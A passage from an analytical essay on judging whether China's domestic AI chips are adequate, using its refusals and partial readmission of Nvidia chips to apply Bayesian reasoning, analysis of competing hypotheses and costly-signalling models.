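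Evidence also becomes less relevant over time, because China's chips change. The refusal of September 2025 is evidence about the chips China had then, and weaker evidence about those it will have in 2027. It is more reasonable to apply evidence from the reopening to earlier chips, since chips that were inadequate for training in July 2026 were probably no better the year before.

### Why details can be more diagnostic than the headline

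The reopening was informative because of its details: China admitted some foreign chips, for certain companies and for training. Each detail is a further observation with its own likelihood ratio:

P(ban and exemption | A) = P(ban | A) × P(exemption | ban, A)

The ban may be about equally probable under every explanation, while the exemption may be more probable under some than others. An observation can be strong evidence for a hypothesis without being very probable under it. In a fictitious case about attacks on Iranian oil facilities, Valtorta and colleagues give one sign a probability of 0.7 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 70. The Israeli minister's remark is more probable under its hypothesis, at 0.99, but its likelihood ratio is only 1.24.

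For China, the most useful details are those that fit some explanations better than others. A government protecting its chipmakers would mainly keep out foreign chips for work that domestic chips can already do tolerably well. A government that feared back doors would pay more attention to who was using the chips, and would exclude them first from sensitive networks. The reported ban in state-funded data centres fits that fear, but it also fits protection, because the state can most easily direct the purchases it pays for. The reported rule of July 2026 that buyers must justify not using a Chinese chip is more useful evidence, because it fits protection well but sufficiency badly.

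Details are also more likely to be wrong, since many come from unnamed sources. The CIA's 1967 model discounted doubtful reports by raising the likelihood ratio to the power of the report's reliability, a number between 0 and 1. A reliability of 1 leaves the ratio unchanged, while a reliability of 0 makes the ratio 1, so the report has no effect on the estimate. With a reliability of 0.5, the reopening in the worked example would reduce the probability of sufficiency to 12 per cent instead of 6. That discount would be too severe for the reopening itself, which Nvidia's sales figures later confirmed. It may be about right for outside analysts' claim that Beijing acted to relieve a training shortage.

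### The explanation nobody listed

The worked example assigns zero probability to everything outside its three explanations, including four of the seven that commentators have offered for China's conduct. Schweitzer cited a remark by the elder Moltke, the Prussian field marshal, that the enemy always has three courses open to him and usually takes the fourth. He also warned against assigning a hypothesis zero probability, because no later evidence can then raise it.

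One remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else", though researchers disagree about whether this is legitimate. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which weighs evidence about consciousness under several theories, leaves out unknown theories because nobody knows how probable they are or what they would predict. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024), on a theory in particle physics, gives explanations nobody has thought of a modest probability based on past experience in similar cases.

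For a single refusal, an analyst can largely get by without knowing how likely the unlisted explanations make it, by calculating the results if they make it impossible and if they make it certain. Suppose the unlisted explanations get 10 per cent of the probability and the three listed ones shrink in proportion, which leaves sufficiency at 18 per cent. After the refusal, sufficiency rises to 24 per cent if the unlisted explanations make a refusal impossible, and to 21 per cent if they make it certain. If the unlisted explanations get 30 per cent instead, the results are 24 and 15 per cent. The ratios among the listed explanations are the same in every case, so protection is always a little over twice as probable as sufficiency after the refusal.

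The reserve for unlisted explanations becomes much more important when something happens that is unlikely under all the listed ones. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.02 under each of the three listed explanations and 0.5 under the unlisted ones. A reserve of 10 per cent then grows to 74 per cent. At that point, the analyst should look for a new explanation instead of adjusting the old ones.

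Once somebody proposes a new explanation, its prior can come out of the reserve. The analyst then has to estimate how probable it made the earlier events. For the substitution explanation, that means estimating how likely a government with access to smuggled and rented compute was to refuse Nvidia's chips and then partly relax that refusal. The analyst risks choosing figures that fit what has already happened. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) also shows that one formal scheme for adding hypotheses in this way loses the usual guarantee that enough evidence will lead to the true hypothesis, and offers a repair. That guarantee is of little practical help when there are only a handful of observations.

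Analysts who rely on intuition will probably reserve too little probability for explanations they haven't listed. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, studied diagrams that list the possible causes of a failure. When the researchers removed some causes from the diagram, people did not move all of those causes' probability to the "all other" category. Similarly, an analyst who lists three explanations for China's conduct will probably give too little probability to the four left out.

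### Do invented numbers give false precision?

Nobody measured the 0.8 or the 0.7 in the worked example. Critics of numerical estimates object that such figures make guesses seem more authoritative than they are. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council defended stating likelihoods in words by saying that exact numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

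The usual reply is that verbal judgements imply the same numbers without stating them. Calling the September order a strong sign of confidence implies a likelihood ratio well above 1, and so implies that a less confident government would probably have acted differently. That claim is easier to challenge when it has a number attached. Analysts will disagree about the number, but Zlotnick noted that they disagree just as much when they use words.

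Replacing a number with words can also cause serious misunderstandings. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 per cent. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested how much information is lost when forecasts are expressed in vague language. They rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events to broader categories and measured how much the squared error grew. Rounding to the seven verbal categories recommended for US intelligence raised the average error by only 0.7 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for three levels of confidence and 31 per cent for two categories. For the best forecasters, rounding to three levels more than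 tripled the error. For most people, well-defined phrases are therefore nearly as good as percentages, and the larger loss comes from terms such as "we assess" that mean little more than "probably". But these questions had public answers, on average within about 76 days of the forecast. Questions about hidden capability may never be settled, so analysts get fewer chances to check whether their estimates are accurate.

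The fear that numbers mislead decision makers has less support. In survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and about 3,000 members of the public, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that people who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. However, participants who estimated probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they used numbers, especially if they were already poor at the task.

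A larger study found much the same overconfidence whether judgements were given in words or in numbers. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 officials from NATO countries and their partners. When officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 58 per cent of the time. In odds, their estimate was 9 to 1 and the actual figure was about 1.4 to 1. These were quick survey answers, not finished intelligence assessments, but likelihoods for a rival's motives are often quick judgements too. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

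Bayes' rule does not correct a badly judged likelihood ratio, but it does help analysts consistently combine the ratios they supply. In experiments at the University of Michigan, students who judged imaginary intelligence reports gave likelihood ratios that implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, yet typically settled on 2 to 1. Calculating the odds from their own ratios would have prevented that mistake. With one ambiguous choice there is little to combine, so the greater danger is that the analyst will exaggerate the ratio.

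Zlotnick proposed repeating the calculation with different figures and investigating any plausible set that reversed the conclusion. In the worked example, the figure that would need the most scrutiny is the 0.1 probability of a reopening under the sufficiency hypothesis. That probability should be higher if officials with enough good chips might still have admitted a few H200s to placate companies used to Nvidia's software. At 0.53, the reopening would no longer count against sufficiency.

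## Analysis of competing hypotheses and how well it works

To use Bayes' rule, an analyst has to estimate the probability of each explanation and the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true. Intelligence agencies also teach a simpler procedure, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst only marks whether each item of evidence fits each explanation. Richards Heuer developed it at the CIA and published it in a 1999 book chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

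Heuer wanted to prevent satisficing, in which an analyst picks the explanation that seems most likely and stops looking once the evidence supports it. The analyst then misses that most of this evidence supports other explanations equally well. Andrew Ng's argument for the sufficiency explanation has this weakness. The Huawei systems he cited fit the idea that China no longer needed Nvidia, but a government protecting a weaker chip industry would have promoted the same systems.

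*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) traces the spread of structured techniques to the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq. A 2004 US law made these techniques compulsory, and a 2009 US government handbook called ACH "highly effective" without citing evidence. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis*, a 2025 article in the CIA's journal, still describes Heuer's work as widely influential but argues that he was wrong to treat analysis as a problem of psychology.

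### The eight steps

The analyst starts by listing the possible hypotheses, preferably with other people, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. Heuer advises keeping any hypothesis that is unproven but not disproved. In 1998, US intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, but India then tested them. Heuer argues that ACH would have kept the hypothesis that India was secretly preparing a test under consideration, since a lack of visible preparations does not count against it. He wrote this after the tests, when it was easy to know which hypothesis to include.

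In step 2 the analyst lists the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything that should have happened but did not. In step 3 the analyst draws a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and rates one row at a time. Working by row makes the analyst compare each item with every hypothesis. Heuer likens evidence that fits every hypothesis to a high temperature, from which a doctor can infer that a patient is ill but little about which illness it is.

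In step 4 the analyst deletes the rows that do not help to separate the hypotheses, and rewords, splits or merges hypotheses where necessary. In step 5 the analyst reads down the columns and tries to disprove each hypothesis. The most likely hypothesis is usually the one with the least evidence against it, even if others have more evidence in their favour. The analyst then checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items that may be wrong (step 6), reports the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses (step 7), and names future events that would change the conclusion (step 8).

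### The chip refusals in a matrix

The matrix below applies the method to China's refusals of Nvidia chips. C means consistent, I means inconsistent, and N means neutral. Other analysts could reasonably dispute several of the ratings.

| Evidence | Sufficiency | Protection | Bargaining | Security | Substitution | Low-priority | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop buying Nvidia chips, September 2025 | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
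| Official complaints about security risks | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Block on the stronger H200, January 2026 | C | C | I | C | C | C | C |
| Permits for some H200s, if buyers explain why Chinese chips will not do, July 2026 | I | C | C | N | N | I | I |
| H200 servers at three times the previous year's price | I | C | C | C | I | N | C |
| Report that the Ministry of State Security helped firms smuggle chips | I | N | N | I | C | I | C |
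| Number of inconsistencies | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first two rows drop out of the analysis because they fit every explanation. A government could raise security concerns whatever its real motive, and Heuer's example treats a public statement by Saddam Hussein the same way. The September order, which Ng relied on, also drops out.

Of the remaining rows, three are inconsistent with the sufficiency explanation, two with the low-priority explanation and none with the protection explanation. The other four explanations have one inconsistency each.

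Protection's lead depends heavily on one cell, its rating against the smuggling report. Smuggled Nvidia chips compete with Huawei's, so another analyst might rate the report as inconsistent with protection, which would leave five explanations tied. Removing the report, which relies on unnamed officials, would leave protection tied with security for first place. Sufficiency would still have the most inconsistencies after either change.

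Splitting the security explanation into fear of back doors and fear of a cut-off, as step 4 allows, also changes the result. The smuggling report counts only against the fear of back doors, so the column for the fear of a cut-off has no inconsistencies and ties with protection.

For step 8, the price of H200 servers is useful to watch. Nvidia has stopped shipping the chip to China, so a fall in the price would suggest that Chinese chips had begun to replace it, unless smuggling had increased.

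### When two explanations are true at once

ACH works best when only one of the hypotheses can be true, but several of these explanations can be true together. Jeff Smith's account, for example, combines protection with substitution. The high price of H200 servers counts against substitution alone but not against Smith's combination, in which smuggling only eases a shortage that Beijing's policy creates.

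Adding a column for the combination of substitution and protection causes a logical problem. The combination has no inconsistencies and substitution has one, so ACH ranks the combination as more likely. But if the substitution column includes cases where protection also applies, it covers every case the combination covers, so it cannot be less probable.

An analyst could make the columns mutually exclusive by giving every combination of motives its own column, but seven motives produce 127 combinations, and Heuer thought that more than seven hypotheses might be unmanageable. Asking which motive mattered most is simpler. To forecast China's capability, the analyst could use two columns, one for adequate chips and one for inadequate chips, and consider the motives when rating the evidence.

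### What counting inconsistencies leaves out

Heuer warned that the number of inconsistencies gives only a rough ranking, because some evidence is much stronger than other evidence. Suppose two items are each half as probable under one hypothesis as under its rivals, while a single item is one-fortieth as probable under a second hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the evidence is 4 to 1 against the first and 40 to 1 against the second. The second would still rank higher on a simple count, because it has only one inconsistency.

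Later versions of ACH reduce this problem by distinguishing "inconsistent" from "very inconsistent". In the scoring used by a common software tool, a very inconsistent item counts for 4 if it is both credible and relevant, and for 1 if it is low on both. Consistent evidence still counts for nothing. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, a hypothesis with four highly consistent items and one highly inconsistent item ranks below a hypothesis with one mildly inconsistent item and almost nothing in its favour. In the chip matrix, the smuggling report might be three times as probable under substitution as under protection, but this would not improve substitution's score.

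Mandel and colleagues suspect that this rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that scientists can refute theories but never prove them. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but a high price for Nvidia's chips only makes it less probable that Chinese chips are adequate.

ACH can also count related evidence more than once. Adding a row to the matrix for the Chinese orders of more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards would give sufficiency a fourth inconsistency, even though the orders and the high H200 price largely reflect the same shortage. ACH has no rule for such cases. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

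The matrix also has no place for priors, or base rates. The low-priority explanation starts out as likely as protection, even though far fewer experts believe it. Heuer never defined "consistent" exactly, so some analysts may take it to mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, and others that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence.

### Putting probabilities into the matrix

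As a partial remedy, Heuer suggested that the analyst replace the plus or minus in each cell with the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying the numbers in a column by each other and by the hypothesis's prior probability then gives the same result as Bayes' rule, provided the items of evidence are independent given the hypothesis.

Analysts have to multiply the probabilities of the items of evidence under each hypothesis, rather than add them. According to Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, a British defence intelligence manual tells analysts to score the probability of each item from 0 to 4 and add up the scores. A hypothesis with four scores of 4 and one of 0 then beats a hypothesis that scores 3 on all five items, by 16 to 15. But if the 0 means that the item was almost impossible under the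 first hypothesis, multiplying the probabilities would put that hypothesis far behind.

The intermediate variables in Valtorta and colleagues' version of ACH also help when pieces of evidence are related. If one shortage caused both the high H200 price and the graphics-card orders, the analyst can add the shortage as a variable so that the price and the orders don't count as independent evidence.

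Pope and Jøsang's version uses subjective logic, which separates doubt about a hypothesis from ignorance about it. Each opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, together with a base rate a. The resulting probability is:

P = b + a × u

Suppose an analyst knows little about Huawei's chips and assigns 0.2 to the belief that they are adequate, 0.3 to disbelief and 0.5 to uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.2, the probability that they are adequate is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. A well-informed analyst with a belief of 0.3, a disbelief of 0.7 and no uncertainty also gets 30 per cent. The percentage alone does not show how much each analyst knows, which matters when deciding whether to collect more evidence.

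In this version the analyst judges how likely each item is if the hypothesis is true and how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. A calculation then combines these judgements with the base rate to produce an opinion about the hypothesis. This takes more work because each cell needs two judgements, so the chip matrix would need 84.

Training analysts to use Bayes' rule directly may be more practical. In an earlier study that Karvetski and Mandel describe, analysts gave probabilities for two competing hypotheses in each of eight problems and then chose between them. Only 53 per cent always chose the hypothesis they had rated as more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83 per cent did.

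### Does ACH reduce bias towards a favoured hypothesis?

Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, ran an early test of ACH with intelligence analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) presented his work as support for more structured methods, but ACH helped the analysts find the right answer to one problem and not to another.

Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) first described the experiment in a technical report with the same title. The 24 participants worked for a large research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. They read 60 items of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa and judged three possible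 causes. Twelve used ACH as they read. The other twelve filled in a matrix only at the end, so that the researchers could compare their ratings.

In both groups, people who favoured a hypothesis tended to rate the next batch of evidence as more supportive of it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, a difference that was not significant. ACH helped participants with no analytic experience, for whom the correlation was 0.19 with the method and 0.77 without it, but this comparison involved only two small groups, of seven and five people. ACH made no significant difference for experienced analysts.

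The researchers arranged the evidence so that friction ended up as the cause of the explosion with the least evidence against it, so by Heuer's rule ACH users should have preferred it. On average, they were still slightly more confident in the cause they had favoured at the start, although some may have interpreted the evidence differently from the researchers.

Whitesmith (2019) tested ACH on an intelligence scenario and, according to Karvetski and Mandel, found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. Whitesmith has defended small samples in this field, pointing out that many well-known studies of these biases had fewer than 50 participants.

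Some later experiments had larger samples. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024, *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*) gave 161 university students and staff the same information in different layouts. Heuer's layout did not reduce confirmation bias, but a matrix with the hypotheses in rows did. In a separate study of 62 Dutch military analysts, most showed no confirmation bias. If these analysts are typical, ACH has less bias to remove than Heuer assumed.

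Two recent experiments tested ACH on legal judgements. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, an online guide, summarises a 2025 study in which 222 law students assessed an ambiguous homicide case. The students showed no confirmation bias, but those who used ACH became more confident in their judgements of guilt. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 people trained in psychology to act as expert witnesses for the defence, the prosecution side or the court. Participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the accuser's statement, and ACH did not significantly change this. This was a demanding comparison because the control group used the standard German procedure, which already requires experts to test alternative hypotheses.

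### Does ACH make judgements more accurate?

The most direct test of accuracy involved 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them early in their careers. Half received half a day of ACH training and used the method, while the others worked without it. Two papers, one by Mandel and colleagues and the other by Dhami, Belton and Mandel, each reported part of the results.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was, how common 12 characteristics were in each, and which of these characteristics the man had. If the characteristics are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives the Conda tribe the highest probability, 46 per cent.

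| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Used the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Conclusion matched the analyst's own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |

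The difference in average error was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.02 lower error with ACH to 0.11 higher, so ACH is unlikely to improve accuracy much on this task. Random answers would have had an average error of 0.33. ACH users were much better at recognising which clues were useful, as Heuer intended, but this skill had almost no relation to the accuracy of their probabilities.

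The right answer depended on the tribes' sizes. If all four tribes had been equally large, the same 12 clues would have made the Acanda most likely, at 36 per cent, with the Conda at 33. An analyst who handled every clue perfectly but ignored base rates would therefore have chosen the wrong tribe. This put ACH at a disadvantage, though analysts of real countries also have prior knowledge that they should use.

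The experiment did not cleanly compare ACH with unaided intuition, because 14 of the 25 untrained analysts drew a matrix in Heuer's layout on their own initiative. In the trained group, only five analysts followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, and most counted consistent evidence as well. The results therefore apply to ACH as newly trained analysts use it. Stricter use might have produced better or worse results, but an agency that adopts the method can expect similar departures from it.

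Dhami, Belton and Mandel argue that a method that fails on such a tidy task is unlikely to succeed on messier ones. I find this only partly convincing, because Heuer designed the matrix for problems with too much information to keep in mind, and 12 clues with exact percentages remove much of that difficulty. Still, the USS Iowa experiment had 60 items and conflicting expert testimony, and ACH did little to help experienced analysts there either.

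Karvetski and Mandel used more realistic evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases included a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants of varying reliability. The ACH group received a short introduction and followed the steps of the software tool, while the control group used no set method.

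The researchers could not score these answers as right or wrong, so they measured whether each person's judgements were consistent. ACH did not significantly improve consistency on any measure. When two cases had the same structure with the roles reversed, ACH users' probabilities differed by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.18 in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to evidence they had rated as no better than a coin toss, about a third as much as they gave to evidence they considered certain.

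### The audit trail and the list of hypotheses

Defenders of ACH can reply that accuracy is only part of its purpose. Heuer claimed that the matrix leaves an audit trail, which lets colleagues find exactly where they disagree, and that the method helps analysts consider unlikely hypotheses more fairly.

The experiments provide little evidence on whether ACH widens the set of hypotheses people consider, because in most of them the researchers supplied the hypotheses. Dhami, Belton and Mandel mention earlier studies of 27 junior engineers that counted how many hypotheses the engineers produced. In those studies, ACH did not consistently do better than two other techniques, but some members of the comparison groups already knew ACH and may have used it.

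There is more evidence on the audit trail, but it is mixed. In the British experiment, 23 of the 25 ACH users listed all the relevant evidence, compared with 17 of the 25 other analysts. Fifteen ACH users checked how sensitive their conclusions were to changed assumptions, compared with one of the others. The control group was not told to make this check, but a procedure is partly meant to get analysts to make it. However, nine ACH users reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices, which limits how useful those matrices are to a reviewer. The researchers also did not test whether a second analyst could find errors more easily with the matrix than with an ordinary written argument.

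If two analysts disagreed about whether the chip refusals were meant to protect Huawei, such a record would help them see that much depends on how they rate the smuggling report. They would still have to judge how likely it was that a government that wanted to protect Huawei would let its intelligence service smuggle in Nvidia's chips.

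## What a choice reveals when the rival knows it is watched

Heuer compared evidence that fits every hypothesis to a patient's high temperature, which shows that the patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Unlike a temperature, Beijing's decisions about Nvidia's chips may be meant to influence observers, because the Chinese government knows that foreign analysts study them. An analyst therefore has to consider what Beijing may have wanted observers to conclude.

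The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in 1970. States send signals for others to read, and can often do so with little effort. Indices are aspects of a state's behaviour that observers trust because, as *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* summarises the idea, they take too much effort or are too much a part of the state's make-up to fake easily.

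Announcing a chip ban is a signal that almost any government could send. The resulting shortage of computing power is closer to an index, because a government cannot easily fake a shortage that its own companies experience. But the shortage indicates how much Beijing will give up, not how good Chinese chips are, and Beijing can make the sacrifice look larger than it is by tolerating smuggling. The price of H200 servers is a better index of the quality of Chinese chips, because the buyers have little reason to think about foreign analysts.

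### When a refusal separates strong states from weak ones

In the 1970s, economists worked out when an act that takes money or effort is credible evidence about the person who does it. Michael Spence, who later shared a Nobel prize for this work, considered employers who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, explains his argument. Suppose that education teaches nothing useful but takes productive people less effort. If employers pay a high wage only above a certain level of education, productive people may study up to that level while the others find it too much trouble. The employers are then correct to believe that educated applicants are productive. This works only if the required level is neither so low that everyone reaches it nor so high that nobody does.

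The same reasoning applies to a state that refuses foreign chips. Call a state strong if its own chips are adequate, and let V be the benefit of being thought strong instead of weak. A strong state refuses if V exceeds its cost of refusing, and a weak state accepts the chips if V is less than its own cost. A refusal therefore separates the two when:

cost to a strong state < V < cost to a weak state

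The table uses invented numbers. Being thought self-sufficient is worth 10, and refusing costs a strong state 4 and a weak one 15.

| Situation of the weak state | Strong state's gain from refusing | Weak state's gain from refusing | Which states refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitutes for the refused chips | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 15 = −5 | Strong only |
| Smuggled or rented substitutes cut its cost to 7 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 7 = 3 | Both |
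| Substitutes, and protected chip sales worth 8 to it | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 7 + 8 = 11 | Both |

An observer can infer strength from a refusal when there are no substitutes, because only a strong state refuses. When there are substitutes, strong and weak states both refuse, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing from the refusal.

This second result assumes that observers still take a refusal as proof of strength, but they would stop doing so once they realised that weak states refuse too. Suppose instead that the benefit is 10 times the probability of strength that observers assign, and that they regard any state that accepts the chips as weak. If observers start at 80 per cent and both states refuse, the benefit is 8, which still exceeds the 7 that the weak state loses by refusing. If they start at 20 per cent, the benefit when both refuse is only 2. One stable outcome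 is then that the strong state always refuses and the weak state refuses about 11 per cent of the time. A refusal then raises the observers' estimate to 70 per cent, which makes the benefit of bluffing equal to the weak state's loss. Sceptical observers can make a refusal informative again because they reduce the benefit of bluffing.

Scepticism does not have this effect in the last row, because protected sales are worth more to the weak state than the compute it gives up. It would refuse even if no foreigner were watching. The protection motive is therefore a bigger problem than smuggling for judging China's refusals.

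The high price of H200 servers suggests that the harm to the weak state from refusing chips fell by less than assumed in the table. But the companies paid that price, while the planning commission and the internet regulator made the decisions, and officials may have given the companies' losses little weight. The permits of July 2026 also let in some chips for training, which made it easier for a government with inadequate chips to keep refusing the rest. Continued refusal therefore became weaker evidence that the government had enough chips.

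### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a state can make its signals credible, sunk costs and tied hands. A leader who mobilises troops sinks a cost, because the money is spent up front whether or not there is a war. A leader who makes a public threat ties their own hands, because voters or others at home may punish them later for failing to carry it out.

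Each month that China refused Nvidia's H200s, its developers lost computing power they could not recover, but the refusals did little to commit Beijing to keep refusing. Beijing had not published a vow never to buy Nvidia's chips. Such a vow would have embarrassed the government when it let some in, but without one, its embassy could still call China's position consistent.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due later whatever the state does, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the state can recover part of them by acting as it said it would. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters loses fewer people if it does go to war. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when they were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. Spending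 on chip factories is arguably a reducible cost, since China recovers more of the money if it does replace Nvidia. The spending is good evidence that China intends to become self-sufficient, but it would make as much sense if China's chips were still poor.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), brought Quek's work into the debate about AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the same four kinds of cost to ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Without such assurance, a frightened rival might attack before the lead became decisive. In their model, one state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive and chooses how much to spend on a signal. The other sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it does not attack,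 the first state gains overwhelming power and decides whether to use it.

Sunk costs can't signal restraint in this model. An aggressive state would accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, because it gains more from avoiding the attack, which gives it the chance to dominate. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that depend on later behaviour. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But the loss would have to outweigh the gains from domination, and an amount that seems huge today might seem trivial to a country made rich by AI.

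Patell and Guest write about intentions, but a similar problem affects signals of capability. The table gave both states the same benefit from being thought self-sufficient. A weak state may value that reputation more, because it has more to gain if Washington concludes that export controls are futile and drops them. If the reputation were worth 18 to the weak state, it would refuse foreign chips even at a cost of 15, and even if it had no smuggled supply and no chipmakers to protect. Each state compares its own benefit with its own cost, so a refusal doesn't prove strength just because refusing hurts a weak state more.

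### Concealing and revealing

Looking strong does not always help. If Washington believes China can manage without American chips, it may decide controls are pointless, or tighten them to slow a dangerous competitor. Beijing's best policy depends on which reaction it expects. Three models of military secrecy suggest what Beijing might do.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, consider capabilities that may stop working once a rival understands them. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret, because the Soviet Union could have made them quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States needed years to recover some of the ability. But when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Washington revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. It had other ways of listening, and the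 Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, concludes that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they can duplicate it and when the rival may be unable to counter it.

For chips, tighter export controls are the obvious countermeasure. Applied to AI, Green and Long's argument implies that China would readily show what it can do without foreign inputs and hide what Washington could still cut off. A Chinese company that had found a way to get foreign high-bandwidth memory would keep quiet about it. A trained model is safer to show, because export controls can't take it away. Chinese developers do generally release their models, while outsiders struggle to learn how many usable chips Chinese factories make. This pattern supports the theory only weakly, because commercial motives would produce much the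 same result. Free models attract users, and chipmakers want to hide their yields from competitors.

States can also reveal part of a capability. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) suggests showing what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. He also recalls that Soviet warships, with their missiles and guns in plain view, looked more formidable than American ships, which stored missiles inside the hull and were better. Analysts should be similarly careful with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which shows what Huawei can build but not how many units it can make.

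In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken gives making competitors spend money on defences against something they only partly understand as another motive for showing a capability. A display of strength is therefore not always an attempt to deter.

### Feigning weakness

A strong state may prefer to look weak. In the autumn of 1950 the US government judged that China was unlikely to intervene in the Korean War, partly because China had made none of the visible preparations that a serious intervention seemed to need. But China had secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea. In late November American commanders still estimated the number at no more than about 70,000. They launched an offensive on the 24th, and the Chinese army defeated it. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2009) asks why China hid forces that might have deterred the Americans.

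In Slantchev's model, two states dispute a prize worth 1. The first state knows whether it is strong or weak and demands a share. The second accepts the demand or fights, and if it fights, it can first pay for extra arms. He assumes that these arms are worth their cost only against a strong opponent. A strong state therefore wants to look strong while it bargains, but if bargaining fails, it does better if its opponent thought it was weak and didn't buy the extra arms.

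Suppose that extra arms cost 0.1 and cut a strong state's chance of winning from 70 to 50 per cent, but a weak state's only from 30 to 25. Arming is then worthwhile only if the second state gives at least this probability to its opponent being strong:

(0.1 − 0.05) / (0.2 − 0.05) = 1/3

If the second state initially sees a 50 per cent chance that its opponent is strong, Slantchev's formula implies that a strong opponent will make the same modest demand as a weak one half the time. Seeing a modest demand should therefore lower that estimate to 33 per cent. An observer who assumed that strong states always show their strength would wrongly lower it to zero.

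In the model, a strong state feigns weakness less often the more it would gain from catching its opponent unprepared, because the opponent then arms as a precaution even when it thinks the state is fairly unlikely to be strong. Slantchev admits that his account of Korea leaves out a great deal, including the possibility that war was already unavoidable by November.

If China appears strong in AI, the response might be new export controls or more American spending. So even if China's own chips were adequate, it could have a reason to keep buying Nvidia's and to let its executives complain of shortages. A large purchase is therefore weaker evidence that China's chips are inadequate than it would be if the government did not know it was being watched. China's refusals of Nvidia chips do not fit this strategy, since a country pretending to depend on those chips would be unlikely to refuse them.

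The partial reopening of July 2026 could in principle have been a feint. That possibility would justify only a slight increase in the 0.1 probability of a reopening under the sufficiency explanation in the earlier worked example. A feint would have been more useful before ten months of refusals than after them, and would not explain why private buyers were paying so much for H200 servers.

### Deliberate ambiguity

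A state with good news may not publish it, so observers cannot assume that silence means bad news. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows why. Its examples include Israel's silence about nuclear weapons and Iraq's refusal to remove doubts about weapons it no longer had.

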